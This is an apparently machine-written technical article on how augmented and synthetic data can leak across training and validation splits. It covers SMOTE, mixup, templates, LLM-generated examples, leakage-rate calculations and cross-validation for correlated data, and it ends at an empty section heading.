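# Augmented and Synthetic Data and the Independence of Validation Sets

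## What a validation set measures and why independence matters

A validation set is a group of examples with known answers that developers keep out of a machine-learning model's training to estimate how well the model will do on new cases. The estimate is reliable only if the held-out examples are no more closely related to the training examples than new cases will be. Two common ways of enlarging a dataset can violate this condition. Data augmentation makes extra examples by altering or combining existing ones, for instance by rotating a photograph or replacing words in a sentence with synonyms. Synthetic data comes from a program or a trained model rather than from the world. In both cases, the new examples can share content, labels and style with the examples used to make them. If related examples end up in both the training and validation sets, a high score may reflect little more than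 memorization of the training data.

### Training, validation and test sets

Machine learning depends on what Hardt calls "one simple trick" in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), which is splitting the data. Developers usually split it into a training set, a validation set and a test set. The learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, to fit the training set. Developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model, to choose settings that the algorithm does not learn (such as the number of layers in a neural network) and to decide when to stop training. They leave the test set untouched until the end.

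Developers keep a third set because choosing between models is itself a kind of fitting. Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, warns that a developer who lets test scores guide the next version of a model makes the test set an implicit part of training. Some writers swap the names "validation set" and "test set". The difference matters little for independence, since both sets stand in for new cases, and a close relative of those cases in the training set compromises either one.

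When data are scarce, setting a large part aside leaves too little for training, so many researchers instead use k-fold cross-validation, which Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023) describe in *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*. The researcher divides the data into k equal, non-overlapping parts called folds, trains a model on all but one fold, and scores it on the fold left out. The researcher repeats this until each fold has been left out once, then averages the k scores to estimate the model's performance. Researchers usually use ten folds.

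### What the score estimates

The quantity that developers want to know is the generalization error, also called the risk: the loss to expect on a new case. A loss is a number for how wrong a prediction is. In the simplest version for a classifier (a model that assigns categories) it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the risk is just the probability of a mistake. If X is the input, Y the right answer, f the trained model and ℓ the loss, then

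R(f) = E[ ℓ(Y, f(X)) ]

where E stands for the average over all the cases the world might supply. Nobody can compute this without knowing the true distribution of cases. What developers can compute is the average loss on N held-out examples:

R_test(f) = (1/N) × [ ℓ(Y₁, f(X₁)) + … + ℓ(Y_N, f(X_N)) ]

The test error is a fair estimate of the risk if the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). "Identically distributed" means every example comes from the same distribution, which should also be the distribution of future cases. "Independent" means knowing one example gives no information about another beyond what the distribution already gives. *Estimating the risk with a test sample*, a short textbook page from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, calls independence the "warranty" on the estimate, because without it the test error no longer counts as an estimate of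 the risk.

Once training ends, f is fixed. If a held-out example is a fresh draw, independent of the training data, the expected loss on it is R(f) by definition. The average loss over N such examples is therefore an unbiased estimate of R(f), and by the law of large numbers it converges to R(f) as N grows. If the held-out examples are related to training examples, the expected loss on them tends to be lower than on unrelated examples, because f was partly fitted to the training examples they resemble. The average then converges to the model's expected loss on examples related to its training data, so adding more examples of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

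Whether the held-out examples are independent of one another affects how much random error the estimate has. A validation set can lack this independence even when none of its examples is related to a training example.

### Copies made during training and copies saved to disk

Shorten, Khoshgoftaar and Furht (2021), in *Text Data Augmentation for Deep Learning*, define augmentation as a set of algorithms that construct synthetic data from an available dataset. Typically the change is small and should leave the right answer alone: a cat is still a cat after rotation. Their wording folds augmentation into synthetic data, and the border is indeed blurred, because a language model that paraphrases a sentence is doing both. What matters for validation is descent. Call an original example, template or prompt a seed, and anything that a program or model makes from it a descendant. A seed and all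 its descendants form a family. (The number that starts a random number generator also goes by the name of seed; "random seed" keeps the two apart.)

Developers can make altered copies during training, which is called *online* augmentation, or generate and store them beforehand, which is called *offline* augmentation. *A scoping review of transfer learning research on medical image analysis* (2020) reports that online augmentation saves memory but slows training, while offline augmentation uses more memory but makes training faster. Developers therefore have an ordinary engineering reason to save copies, unrelated to evaluation.

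Altered copies of images can end up in the validation set more easily with offline augmentation than with online augmentation. In online augmentation, the training program takes a few training images, alters them at random, trains on the altered versions and then discards them. The data has to be split before any copy exists, so no copy can end up in the validation set. In offline augmentation, the altered files sit on disk beside the originals. A script that later shuffles the folder before splitting it will treat every file as a separate example, and the files may not record which original they came from.

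Saving augmented copies of images causes trouble when it happens before the dataset is split. *Beyond Nearest Neighbor Interpolation in Data Augmentation* (2025), which used a dataset of 421 X-ray images and saved copies to reduce computation, avoided this by splitting first. It divided the images into 295 for training, 84 for validation and 42 for testing, then made two copies of each training image. These 590 copies brought the training set to 885 images and left the other two sets unchanged.

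### A thousand photographs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 photographs of birds, each taken on a different occasion and labelled with the species. To get more training data, the developer saves four altered copies of every photograph: one mirrored, one rotated, one cropped and one brightened. The developer then shuffles the resulting 5,000 files, puts 4,000 into the training set and keeps 1,000 for validation.

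Although no file is in both sets, nearly every held-out picture has a close relative in the training set, which a search for identical files would not detect. Take one held-out file, the mirrored picture of a kingfisher on a branch. The folder also contains the original and three other copies. The shuffle gave each of these four files roughly a four-in-five chance of going into training, so on average about three of them are there. The four rarely all land in the validation set, so in nearly every case the model has trained on the same bird, branch and evening light, with the label "kingfisher".

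A new photograph has no near-copies in the training set, so to label it the model must have learned something about kingfishers, whereas it can label the held-out file just by recognising the branch. The difference is greatest for a nearest-neighbour model, which copies the label of the most similar training example. Such a model simply stores its training examples, as Sasse and colleagues note, and so scores perfectly when tested on them. If the alterations are mild, it will do almost as well on the developer's held-out files, because the nearest training example will usually be a copy of the same picture. That score doesn't show how well the model would label a new photograph of a kingfisher, which is what the validation set was meant to measure.

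This example also departs from i.i.d. data in a second, smaller way. About four fifths of the held-out files are mirrored, rotated, cropped or brightened, unlike the photographs that users will bring later. Lones points out that a model may overfit the characteristics of augmented data, and that a test set full of augmented data cannot reveal this overfitting.

Splitting the original files before making the augmented copies would have helped. A separate test set would not help if the developer took it from the same shuffled folder, because other versions of its files would also be in the training set. Cross-validation would not help either, because it would repeat the mistake in every fold and average the results.

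The problem is worse in some real datasets than in this example. Borkowski, Bui and colleagues (2019), in *Lung and Colon Cancer Histopathological Image Dataset (LC25000)*, started with 1,250 tissue images, 250 for each of five classes. They used random rotations of up to 25 degrees and random flips to expand these to 25,000 files, an average of twenty per original, and released the expanded set. Anyone who splits that set at random repeats the bird developer's mistake, even without augmenting anything themselves. Sunitha and Vellingiri (2026), in *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification*, divided the 15,000 lung images at random into training, validation and test sets. They acknowledge that versions of one source image may appear in all three, and add that the release includes no list matching copies to sources. *Flawed Datasets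 of Monkeypox Skin Images*, a critique of another medical image collection, notes that augmented images are usually not meant to be kept or shared, partly to prevent this kind of misuse.

Some projects use both kinds of augmentation. For *EffAtt-LungNet*, another lung-tissue classifier, the researchers first used saved copies to expand each LC25000 class from 5,000 images to 8,500. They then split the result and applied random alterations only to the training part, during training. Restricting these alterations to the training part is sound, but it does not prevent related images that were already in the dataset from ending up on both sides of the split.

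### Where the error belongs among kinds of leakage

These problems are all forms of leakage, which is any route by which training gives a model information about the validation examples that it would not have about new cases. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) provides the most widely used classification, with eight types in three groups. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 papers that reported errors across 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 studies, and found leakage in every field. They regard the count as a lower bound. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 affected studies in 30 fields.

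| Group | Type | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No clean separation of training and test data | No test set | Researchers score the model on the data that trained it |
| | Pre-processing before the split | A step such as filling in missing values or oversampling uses the whole dataset |
| | Feature selection before the split | Test data help to decide which input variables the model gets |
| | Duplicates | The same record lies on both sides |
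| Illegitimate features | (no subtypes) | An input gives the answer away, such as a blood-pressure drug in a model that predicts high blood pressure |
| Test set from the wrong distribution | Temporal leakage | The test set contains data older than the training data |
| | Non-independence | Training and test examples come from the same people or units |
| | Sampling bias | The test set leaves out part of the population, such as borderline cases |

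The bird photographs fit two of these types. Copying before splitting is pre-processing on the whole dataset, which Kapoor and Narayanan illustrate with oversampling, a similar practice. It results in non-independence between training and test samples, which they illustrate with a study that had different tissue images from the same patient in both sets. (The duplicates type is close, but altered copies are not identical records.) Non-independence can also arise without such pre-processing. Sasse and colleagues describe a brain-imaging dataset that includes twins and siblings. Although no one copied any data, a random split that separates twins is, in their words, "akin to duplicating the samples albeit noisily". Checking that no augmentation preceded the split is therefore useful, but it does not establish independence.

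Kapoor and Narayanan count non-independence between training and test data as leakage unless the claim concerns cases with the same dependence. For example, software that recognises cropped or mirrored pictures from a fixed archive will be used on altered copies of its training photographs, so the shuffled folder would be a reasonable test of it. The same folder is a bad test of a bird classifier. Whether a split is independent enough depends on what the model is for.

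In *Don't Push the Button!*, Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024) compare this scheme with two others, which call augmentation before the split "late split" and "overlap leakage". They object that all three schemes mix leakage with biased evaluation. Sampling bias, for instance, distorts a score without passing any knowledge from the test data into training. That seems right about sampling bias, but the photographs still count as leakage, because in their case knowledge does pass from the test data into training.

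### When the warning appeared

In medical data the condition of interest is often rare, and researchers compensate by oversampling, which means adding examples of the rare class. They may repeat existing examples or use SMOTE, a method that places a new example at a random point on the line between a rare-class example and one of its nearest neighbours, so that each new example derives from two existing ones. By the early 2010s a number of published studies had oversampled a whole dataset and then run cross-validation on the result, a practice that predates the warning against it.

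Blagus and Lusa (2015), in *Joint use of over- and under-sampling techniques and cross-validation*, named several of these studies and examined the practice directly. To their knowledge, they were the first to evaluate the bias it causes, although two earlier groups had studied a similar bias from choosing variables outside the cross-validation loop. They explained that oversampling produces examples similar or identical to the originals, and that these new examples are easier to classify when the originals are in the training folds. The same explanation applies to the birds. Randomly discarding examples of the common class creates no new examples, and it did not cause this bias. Oversampling inflated the score by amounts ranging from marginal to very large.

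Their entry is the earliest on the Princeton University list for joint pre-processing of training and test data. The advice has since become standard, and Lones gives it its own heading, "Don't do data augmentation before splitting your data". It has also reached applied work far from medicine. *RT-DETR-SoilCuc*, a study of germinating cucumber seeds, notes that offline augmentation can put versions of one image into both the training and testing sets and inflate accuracy. Even so, the 2024 entries on the Princeton list include reviews from mining and affective computing (machine recognition of emotion) that found researchers still pre-processing training and test data together.

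## What each kind of generation passes from seed to descendant

To judge whether a validation set is independent, the developer first needs to trace which examples are related. For every method that made part of the data, this means knowing what a new example copies, what changes, and how many parents it has. A parent is any original, template, prompt or earlier descendant that the method took directly as input to make that example.

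| Method | What the descendant keeps | What changes | Parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, flip or colour change | Subject, setting, label | Framing, orientation, brightness or hue | 1 |
| Overlapping windows | Most of the raw readings | Start and end times | 1 recording |
| SMOTE (a point between two rare-class examples) | Class label, values close to both parents' | Exact position | Usually 2 |
| Mixup (a blend of two examples) | Traces of both inputs and both labels | The proportions | 2 |
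| Paraphrase or back-translation | Meaning, label | Wording | 1 |
| Template with filled slots | Sentence frame, reasoning steps, rule for the answer | Names, numbers, places | 1 template |
| Language model shown examples | Topic, format, often the label | Most of the wording | As many as the prompt holds |
| Generator trained on the dataset | Patterns of the whole dataset | Individual details | Every original |

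### Images and recordings

Crops, flips and colour changes are the simplest case. In *mixup*, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017) describe such methods as drawing new examples from the "vicinity" of a training image, and point out that this assumes everything in the vicinity belongs to the same class. Whether the assumption holds depends on the task. It holds for birds but can fail for letters, since a mirrored "b" is a "d".

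Some newer methods alter far more of the picture and still have a single photograph as parent. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAug*, make training images for robot arms by replacing the whole scene behind the robot. Their program first marks the pixels that show the robot and the objects it handles. An image generator then produces a complete new background from a text prompt, and the program pastes the marked pixels on top:

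I_new = M × I + (1 − M) × I_background

where M is 1 for the marked pixels and 0 elsewhere. Two such images may seem to come from different rooms, yet the gripper and the cup in them are identical down to the pixel. The prompts draw on a library of 500 background descriptions, so images with different parents can also have similar backgrounds.

The usual way to get more examples from a recording is to cut it into overlapping windows. If each window holds L readings and a new one starts every s readings, neighbouring windows share a fraction (L − s)/L of their data. In *Smart Furniture-Embedded Bed-Interaction and Multimodal Room Sensing with Sleep-Aware Hierarchical Fusion*, a study of bedroom sensors, 30-second windows started every 10 seconds, so neighbours shared 20 seconds of data. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (Platte, Thomanek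 and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example from smartphone recordings of the magnetic field in mines, where windows of 700 readings start one reading apart and neighbours share 99.86% of their data.

Windows overlap with more than their nearest neighbours. Windows k steps apart share (L − ks)/L of their readings until ks reaches L, so each bedroom window overlaps two others on either side and each mine window overlaps 699. Shi, Zhang and Shi (2026), in *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests*, note that 75% overlap yields about four times as many windows from the same readings as cutting without overlap. They also found that adjacent windows with no overlap were still dependent, as expected when both come from one person on one walk. It is therefore safer to treat the whole recording, and sometimes the person, as the seed.

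### Points between two examples

Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues (2002), in *SMOTE*, give the exact rule by which this oversampling method places a new example between its two parents. For a rare-class example x_i, the program finds its nearest neighbours within the rare class (five in their version) and picks one of them, x_j, at random. It then draws a random number λ between 0 and 1 and computes

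x_new = x_i + λ(x_j − x_i)

Their worked example has x_i = (6, 4) and x_j = (4, 3). The difference is (−2, −1), so λ = 0.5 gives (5, 3.5), halfway between the two, and λ = 0.1 gives (5.8, 3.9), which is nearly the seed itself. The new point gets the rare-class label. (The pseudo-code in the same paper draws a fresh λ for every coordinate, which would place the point anywhere in the rectangle between the parents and not only on the line. It has two parents either way.)

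Every rare-class example serves as a seed and can also be the partner of several neighbours, so shared descendants link one example to the next through the class. Descendants also depend, more loosely, on examples that aren't their parents, because the neighbour search covers the whole rare class. Removing (4, 3) from the data would give (6, 4) a different set of partners and change descendants that never had (4, 3) as a parent.

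Some variants of SMOTE produce examples with more or fewer than two parents. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, compared 37 methods of this family and found that 22 change how the partner is chosen. Their definition of the family also includes methods that blend more than two examples. Santos, Soares and colleagues, in *Cross-Validation for Imbalanced Datasets*, describe several variants that affect tracing. Safe-Level-SMOTE sometimes sets λ to 0, which produces an exact copy. Borderline-SMOTE2 places some new points up to halfway between a rare example and a common-class neighbour, so one parent has a different label from the descendant. Another method groups the rare class into clusters and adds the centre of each cluster as a new example, whose parents are all the members of that cluster.

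Mixup, the method that Zhang, Cisse and colleagues introduced, takes two training examples at random, whatever their classes, and blends the labels as well as the inputs:

x_new = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j

y_new = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

A label y is a list with one number per class, 1 for the right class and 0 for the rest. With λ = 0.7, mixing an image of a kingfisher with an image of a robin produces an image in which each pixel is 70% kingfisher and 30% robin, and the label is 0.7 "kingfisher" and 0.3 "robin".

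Most blends are less even than that. The program draws λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, and Zhang, Cisse and colleagues improved results on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with α between 0.1 and 0.4. At α = 0.2, one parent gets more than 90% of the weight in about two-thirds of draws, so the typical blend is nearly a copy of one picture, with a faint trace of another. Their program mixes examples within each small batch during training, after the split. If a developer instead saves the blends and splits the data later, each blend can link two families.

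### Reworded text

Each paraphrase or back-translation comes from a single seed. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (2019) defines back-translation as translating a text from language A into language B and then back into A. The back-translated text should keep the seed's meaning, but the developer has little control over which of the seed's words it keeps.

In *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?*, Radliński, Guściora and Kocoń (2025) measured how much of the seed is left. They reworded Reddit comments that express rare emotions such as grief and pride, then compared each result with its original using Jaccard dissimilarity and cosine similarity. Jaccard dissimilarity is the share of distinct words across the two texts that appear in only one of them. Cosine similarity compares lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent each text's meaning,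 with 1 for the closest match.

| Method | Jaccard dissimilarity | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation with DeepL | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Paraphrase with GPT-4, one at a time | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Back-translation with GPT-4-turbo | 0.96 | 0.15 |

A GPT-4 paraphrase shared fewer than one distinct word in five with its seed but kept much of the meaning. The GPT-4-turbo results were more than twice as long as the originals on average and had little in common with them in wording or meaning, yet they kept the seed's emotion label. Radliński and colleagues also used ten intermediate languages for each translation system, so one comment could have ten descendants from a single system.

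### Templates

A template is a text with slots for names, numbers and other details. In *Training and Evaluating Language Models with Template-based Data Generation*, Zhang (2024) had GPT-4 write 7,473 templates for school arithmetic problems and filled each one a thousand times to make TemplateGSM, a dataset of 7,473,000 problems. *Reforming the Mechanism* (2026) prints one of the templates beside a filled version, in which Rosy Plascencia sells 238 air fryers in April and more in May, and the reader must find the total. Other problems from that template have a different seller, product and place, but the same sentences, steps and rule for computing the answer.

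A template may itself be derived from an existing question. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 test questions from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated 50 versions from each. Each original question and its 50 versions therefore form a family of 51. TemplateGSM's templates may also derive from GSM8K, since there are 7,473 of them, exactly the number of training questions in GSM8K. This is a guess, because Zhang says only that GPT-4 wrote the templates, but it illustrates how a dataset can derive from human-written questions without any record of them in its files.

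Large datasets can come from few templates. *Conversational Lexicography* (2025) generated 1,270,113 example questions about dictionary data from 189 templates. Its test set includes at least one example from every template and at most a tenth of each template's examples, so nearly all test questions differ from some training question only in the words filled in.

Slot fillers can also link examples from different templates. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which uses templates to produce safety-training prompts in many languages, warns that a generator may reuse the same few entities, so the dataset looks large but is "redundant underneath". When there are few possible fillings, even exact repeats occur. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that 23.2% of the test examples in one task of bAbI, a set of short computer-generated stories with questions, also appeared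 in its training set. In StepGame, another dataset of generated stories, the overlap was 1.09% before distracting details were added, all of it among the shortest problems, which have the fewest possible variants.

### Language models that write from examples

A language model can also write a new example after reading several old ones in its prompt, which makes every example in the prompt a parent. Later methods followed the approach of Self-Instruct, a 2022 method for generating instructions to train language models. It began with a pool of 175 tasks written by people. Each prompt contained eight instructions from the pool, normally six written by people and two the model had written earlier, and the model wrote new ones. New instructions joined the pool if their wording was not too similar to that of existing ones, and they could then become parents.

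Families merge quickly under this scheme. If each prompt contains six of the 175 original tasks at random, the chance that a given task has not appeared after 200 prompts is about (1 − 6/175)^200, or one in a thousand. By then, chains of common descendants connect practically the whole pool. The output may take its topic from one example and use nothing from the other seven, but nobody can tell from the output alone which examples influenced it.

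Evol-Instruct, from 2023, works on one instruction at a time. A language model either makes the instruction harder, for instance by adding a constraint, or writes a new one inspired by it. The procedure then repeats on the result. After four rounds, a descendant may share hardly any text with its seed, although each step had only one parent.

Pipelines from 2025 and 2026 still use these patterns. Among the methods that *Transplant Then Regenerate* (2025) compares, GPT3Mix puts several randomly chosen seeds into one prompt, while AugGPT asks for several rewordings of each training sentence. LLM2LLM generates new examples from those that the model being trained got wrong. Its choice of seeds therefore depends on everything that model learned from, and a developer who ran the same loop on validation mistakes would be turning validation data into training data. In *How I Aligned Your Model*,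 the variants of one original span several languages, so related examples may not share an alphabet.

A prompt doesn't have to contain examples. Radliński and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write comments given only the name of an emotion. These comments don't descend from any example in the dataset, but they share a prompt and the style of the model that wrote them.

### A generator trained on the whole dataset

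Some developers train a generator on their own data and then draw new examples from it. The generator's parameters depend on all the originals, so each output may depend on every one of them. Let S be the set of originals and D_G(S) the distribution that the generator learned from it. Zheng, Wu and Li (2023) explain in *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* that outputs drawn from D_G(S) are independent of one another only if S is held fixed. When S varies across the datasets that a developer might have collected, the outputs vary together because they all depend on the same S.

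Zheng and colleagues analyse a simple generator that averages the examples in each class and scatters new points around that average. If a class has 100 originals, replacing one moves the average, and all the outputs for that class, by a hundredth of the difference between the old example and the new one, so each original has a small influence on every output. Their analysis of generators in general includes a term for the most that replacing a single original can change the distribution of outputs. This term would be large for a generator that memorised some of its training images, because removing one of those images could make its near-copies disappear from the output.

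The order of steps matters here too. Suppose a developer trains the generator on all the originals, then sets some originals aside for validation and trains a classifier on the rest plus the generated examples. The validation set contains only originals, none of which are in the classifier's training set. But the generator was trained on those held-out originals, so they are ancestors of the generated examples the classifier is trained on.

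### Inherited labels

Most of these methods copy the label from parent to descendant without checking it, so a wrong label on the seed passes to all its descendants. Suppose one of the thousand bird photographs shows a kingfisher but is labelled "bee-eater". After the developer makes four altered copies of each photograph, five files have the wrong label. The share of wrong labels is still one in a thousand, but the errors now come in a group of related files, and a random split will usually put some of them in the training set and some in the validation set. A model that has memorised the error is then marked correct for answering "bee-eater" on a held-out file, and a model that recognises the kingfisher is marked wrong.

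Neural networks can memorise such errors. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues replaced 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with random ones. By the end of ordinary training, the network's predictions matched all but 0.28% of the corrupted labels. Its error on correctly labelled test images had risen to 16.6%, from a low of 12.7% earlier in training. Memorising the errors lowered the test score because the test images were not copies of the training images, but it should raise the score on held-out copies that have the same wrong labels.

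How an error spreads depends on the method. Mixup passes it on in proportion to the seed's weight, so a mislabelled picture with a weight of 0.3 puts 0.3 of the wrong class into the new label. In SMOTE, a common-class example mislabelled as rare becomes both a seed and a possible partner, and the program adds more examples labelled as rare around it. If the rule that computes a template's answer is wrong, every problem made from that template may be wrong. Zhang's program accepts a problem if its solution code runs and produces a result, which catches crashes but may miss a formula that doesn't match the question. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked that each template reproduced the answer to its original GSM8K question. That check would miss an error in the GSM8K answer itself, but they also reviewed by hand any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

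Generators also introduce their own errors. *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026), a study of the West African languages Hausa and Fongbe, warns that poor translation can put mistakes into back-translated text, and that a language model asked to write both a text and its labels may get the labels wrong.

### Drawing the dependencies

A dependency graph shows all these relations at once, with each example as a point and lines joining examples that may depend on each other. *Generalization bounds for learning under graph-dependence* (Zhang and Amini, 2022) uses a definition in which two groups of examples must be independent whenever no line runs between them. A line allows for dependence but does not show its strength. A graph with a line between every pair is therefore always valid, but it identifies no examples as independent, so the aim is to draw as few lines as the facts allow.

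Take six photographs, A to F, that are independent of one another. A developer makes two altered copies of A (a1 and a2), one of B (b1) and one of E (e1). Mixup, with pairs picked at random, adds a blend of B and C (bc) and a blend of C and D (cd). F has no descendants. Two examples get a line if they have at least one seed in common, counting each photograph as its own seed:

```
    A            B ----- b1             E ---- e1        F
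   / \            \     /
  /   \            \   /
a1 --- a2           bc ------- cd ----- D
                      \       /
                       \     /
                          C
```

The twelve examples fall into four groups: A with its two copies, E with its copy, F alone, and a group of six that contains B, C and D. B and D are as independent as they were at the start, and no line joins them. But B is related to bc, bc to cd, and cd to D, so the developer can't put B and D on different sides of a split without separating two related examples, unless they discard one of the blends. If every descendant had only one parent, B, C and D would have stayed in separate groups.

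SMOTE would need more lines than mixup here, because it searches for neighbours to choose a partner, so the choice depends on the other rare-class examples. A trained generator would need even more. If the developer adds one image from a generator trained on all six photographs, that image gets a line to each of the other twelve examples, which joins the four groups into one.

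## How a shared seed raises the validation score

Leakage inflates a validation score by an amount that depends on how many held-out examples share a seed with training examples, and on how much those training examples help the model. A developer who knows how many examples came from each seed can calculate the number of affected held-out examples before training.

### How often a random split separates a family

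Suppose a family has m members, and a random split sends each example to the training set with probability p. Take one member that lands in the validation set. Each of its m − 1 relatives misses the training set with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^(m−1). The chance that at least one relative is in the training set is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(m−1)

In the bird example, each photograph and its four copies form a family of five, and four fifths of the files go to training. The formula gives 1 − 0.2⁴ = 0.9984, or 99.8%, which leaves one or two of the 1,000 held-out files without a relative in training. (The formula treats each file's assignment as independent. Fixing the training set at exactly 4,000 files changes the result by about one part in 100,000.)

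Changing the share of files used for training hardly helps. With half the files in training, 94% of held-out files would still have a relative in the training set, and in ten-fold cross-validation, where p is 0.9, 99.99% would have one. For the lung and colon tissue images, with about twenty files per original, the chance of a relative in training is practically 100% for any ordinary split. If an example has several parents, m − 1 becomes its number of relatives, which is the number of lines it has in the dependency graph. The blend of B and C in the earlier graph has four lines, so its chance at p = 0.8 is also 99.8%.

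The leakage rate is the share of all held-out examples that have a relative in the training set. When families differ in size, larger families contribute more to it because they contain more files. Suppose the developer makes four copies each of 100 of the 1,000 photographs, perhaps those of a rare species. The folder then holds 1,400 files, of which 500 belong to families of five. The expected leakage rate is 500/1,400 × 99.8%, or about 36%, even though the developer augmented only a tenth of the photographs.

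### From the leakage rate to the score

Let q be the leakage rate, A_related the model's accuracy on held-out examples with relatives in the training set, and A_new its accuracy on those without. The score that the developer sees is the weighted average

A_observed = q × A_related + (1 − q) × A_new

If the unrelated examples are as difficult as future cases, A_new is what the developer wants to know, and the overestimate is

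A_observed − A_new = q × (A_related − A_new)

Suppose that a bird classifier labels 98% of related files correctly but only 80% of new photographs. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity they stay the same however many copies the developer makes. With p = 0.8, the results are:

| Copies saved per photograph | Leakage rate | Observed accuracy | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 80.0% | 0 |
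| 1 | 80% | 94.4% | 14.4 |
| 2 | 96% | 97.3% | 17.3 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 98.0% | 18.0 |

A single copy per photograph already causes most of the inflation in the validation score. In principle, the developer could correct for this by scoring only the held-out files with no other version of the same photograph in the training set, but with four copies per photograph, only one or two such files would remain.

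When the leakage rate is low, the same calculation can give a reassuring answer. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, compared the test and training images of CIFAR-10. They found that about 800 of the 10,000 test images were near-duplicates, meaning that a training image showed the same object in the same pose, perhaps with a different zoom, colour or position. Most classifiers got 99% to 100% of these right. For a model with an overall accuracy of 93% that got all of them right, the decomposition is

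0.93 = 0.08 × 1.00 + 0.92 × A_new

which gives A_new = 0.924. Near-duplicates made up 8% of the test set but raised the score by only about 0.6 points. They could hardly have raised it more, because the model already got more than 92% of the other images right. The overestimate can never exceed q × (1 − A_new), so the same leakage rate can do more harm on a harder task.

CIFAR-100, with its hundred classes, is such a task. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) searched CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for duplicates, including altered copies of the same photo and different photos that look almost alike. They replaced the duplicates in the test sets with new images from the same source and retested six kinds of neural network, including ResNet-110.

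| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images with a duplicate in the training or test set | 3.25% | 10% |
| ResNet-110's error on the whole test set | 5.3% | 26.1% |
| ResNet-110's error on images with a training duplicate | 0% | 2.9% |
| Average rise in error after replacement, six networks | 0.41 points | 2.73 points |

(Recht and colleagues' higher count for CIFAR-10 came from a different search and a different definition, so a leakage rate also depends on what the searcher counts as a relative.)

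Part of the rise in error probably occurred because the replacement images were harder than the images that stayed. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 made 51 more errors after Barz and Denzler replaced 325 images, so it must have misclassified at least 16% of the replacements, compared with only about 5.4% of the original images without a training duplicate. In the decomposition, which uses only the original images, training duplicates account for less than 0.2 points of ResNet-110's 0.51-point rise on CIFAR-10 and about 2.3 of the 3.2 points on CIFAR-100.

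### When dependence does no harm

Relatives in the training set make a score too high only if future cases will lack them. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, stated the exact condition. Let T_k be a held-out fold and T_−k the data that trained the model for that fold. Let T_te be a future case and T_tr the training data of the model that will have to predict it. Cross-validation is unbiased if

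P(T_k, T_−k) = P(T_te, T_tr)

where P is the joint distribution of the two items in brackets. In other words, a held-out example must be related to its training data in the same way as a future case will be. Independence satisfies the condition if future cases will be independent too, but so does any other relationship that is the same on both sides. (Rabinowicz and Rosset set aside the small effect of training on slightly fewer examples in each fold.)

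They proved this for squared error, the usual loss for predicting a number. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (Yuval and Rosset, 2025) extended it to any loss, with a short proof. Because the split is random, every held-out example has the same expected loss, so the expected cross-validation score equals the expected loss on any one of them. That loss depends only on the example and its training data. If the example and its training data have the same joint distribution as a future case and its training data, the expected loss is the same for both, so the expected score equals the generalization error, which is the expected loss on the future case.

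When the condition fails, Yuval and Rosset express the bias as a difference between two covariances, which measure how closely predictions follow the right answers. For a two-class problem with answers and predictions coded as 0 or 1, and a loss of 1 for each mistake,

bias = 2 × [ Cov(held-out prediction, held-out answer) − Cov(new prediction, new answer) ]

Suppose the two classes are equally common among both answers and predictions. If a model is right on 90% of held-out examples, the covariance between its predictions and the answers is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. If it is right on 80% of new cases, the covariance for those is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. Twice the difference is 0.10, which is the 10 points by which cross-validation understates the error. Yuval and Rosset estimate this term by simulating answers from a fitted statistical model, then add it to the ordinary score. Their formula assumes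 that the inputs are independent draws and only the answers are correlated, so it suits repeated measurements of one person better than altered copies of one image. The proof of the condition itself does not need that assumption.

A dataset that Rabinowicz and Rosset analysed illustrates both cases. It records 737,577 purchases by 5,891 customers of one shop on Black Friday, and purchases by the same customer tend to be alike. If the shop wants to predict the value of other purchases that these customers made that day, a random split is fair, because the held-out purchases and the ones to be predicted both have purchases by the same customer in the training data. If the shop wants predictions for new customers, a random split is biased, because the training data will contain none of their purchases. When Rabinowicz and Rosset trained on 100 customers and predicted for 900 others, ordinary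 cross-validation underestimated the error.

The shuffled bird folder fails the condition for the same reason as the split for new customers. *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026), a study of models that predict how a tiny drone moves, applies the same principle to windows cut from flight recordings. According to the paper, a random split can sometimes be valid for interpolation within a recording, but the study tests the harder goal of predicting a new flight.

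A developer can also make the error look too high by keeping all of a customer's purchases on one side of the split when the model will only ever serve known customers. Rabinowicz and Rosset complain that researchers often avoid ordinary cross-validation for correlated data because they wrongly believe it is always biased.

### How leakage can change which model wins

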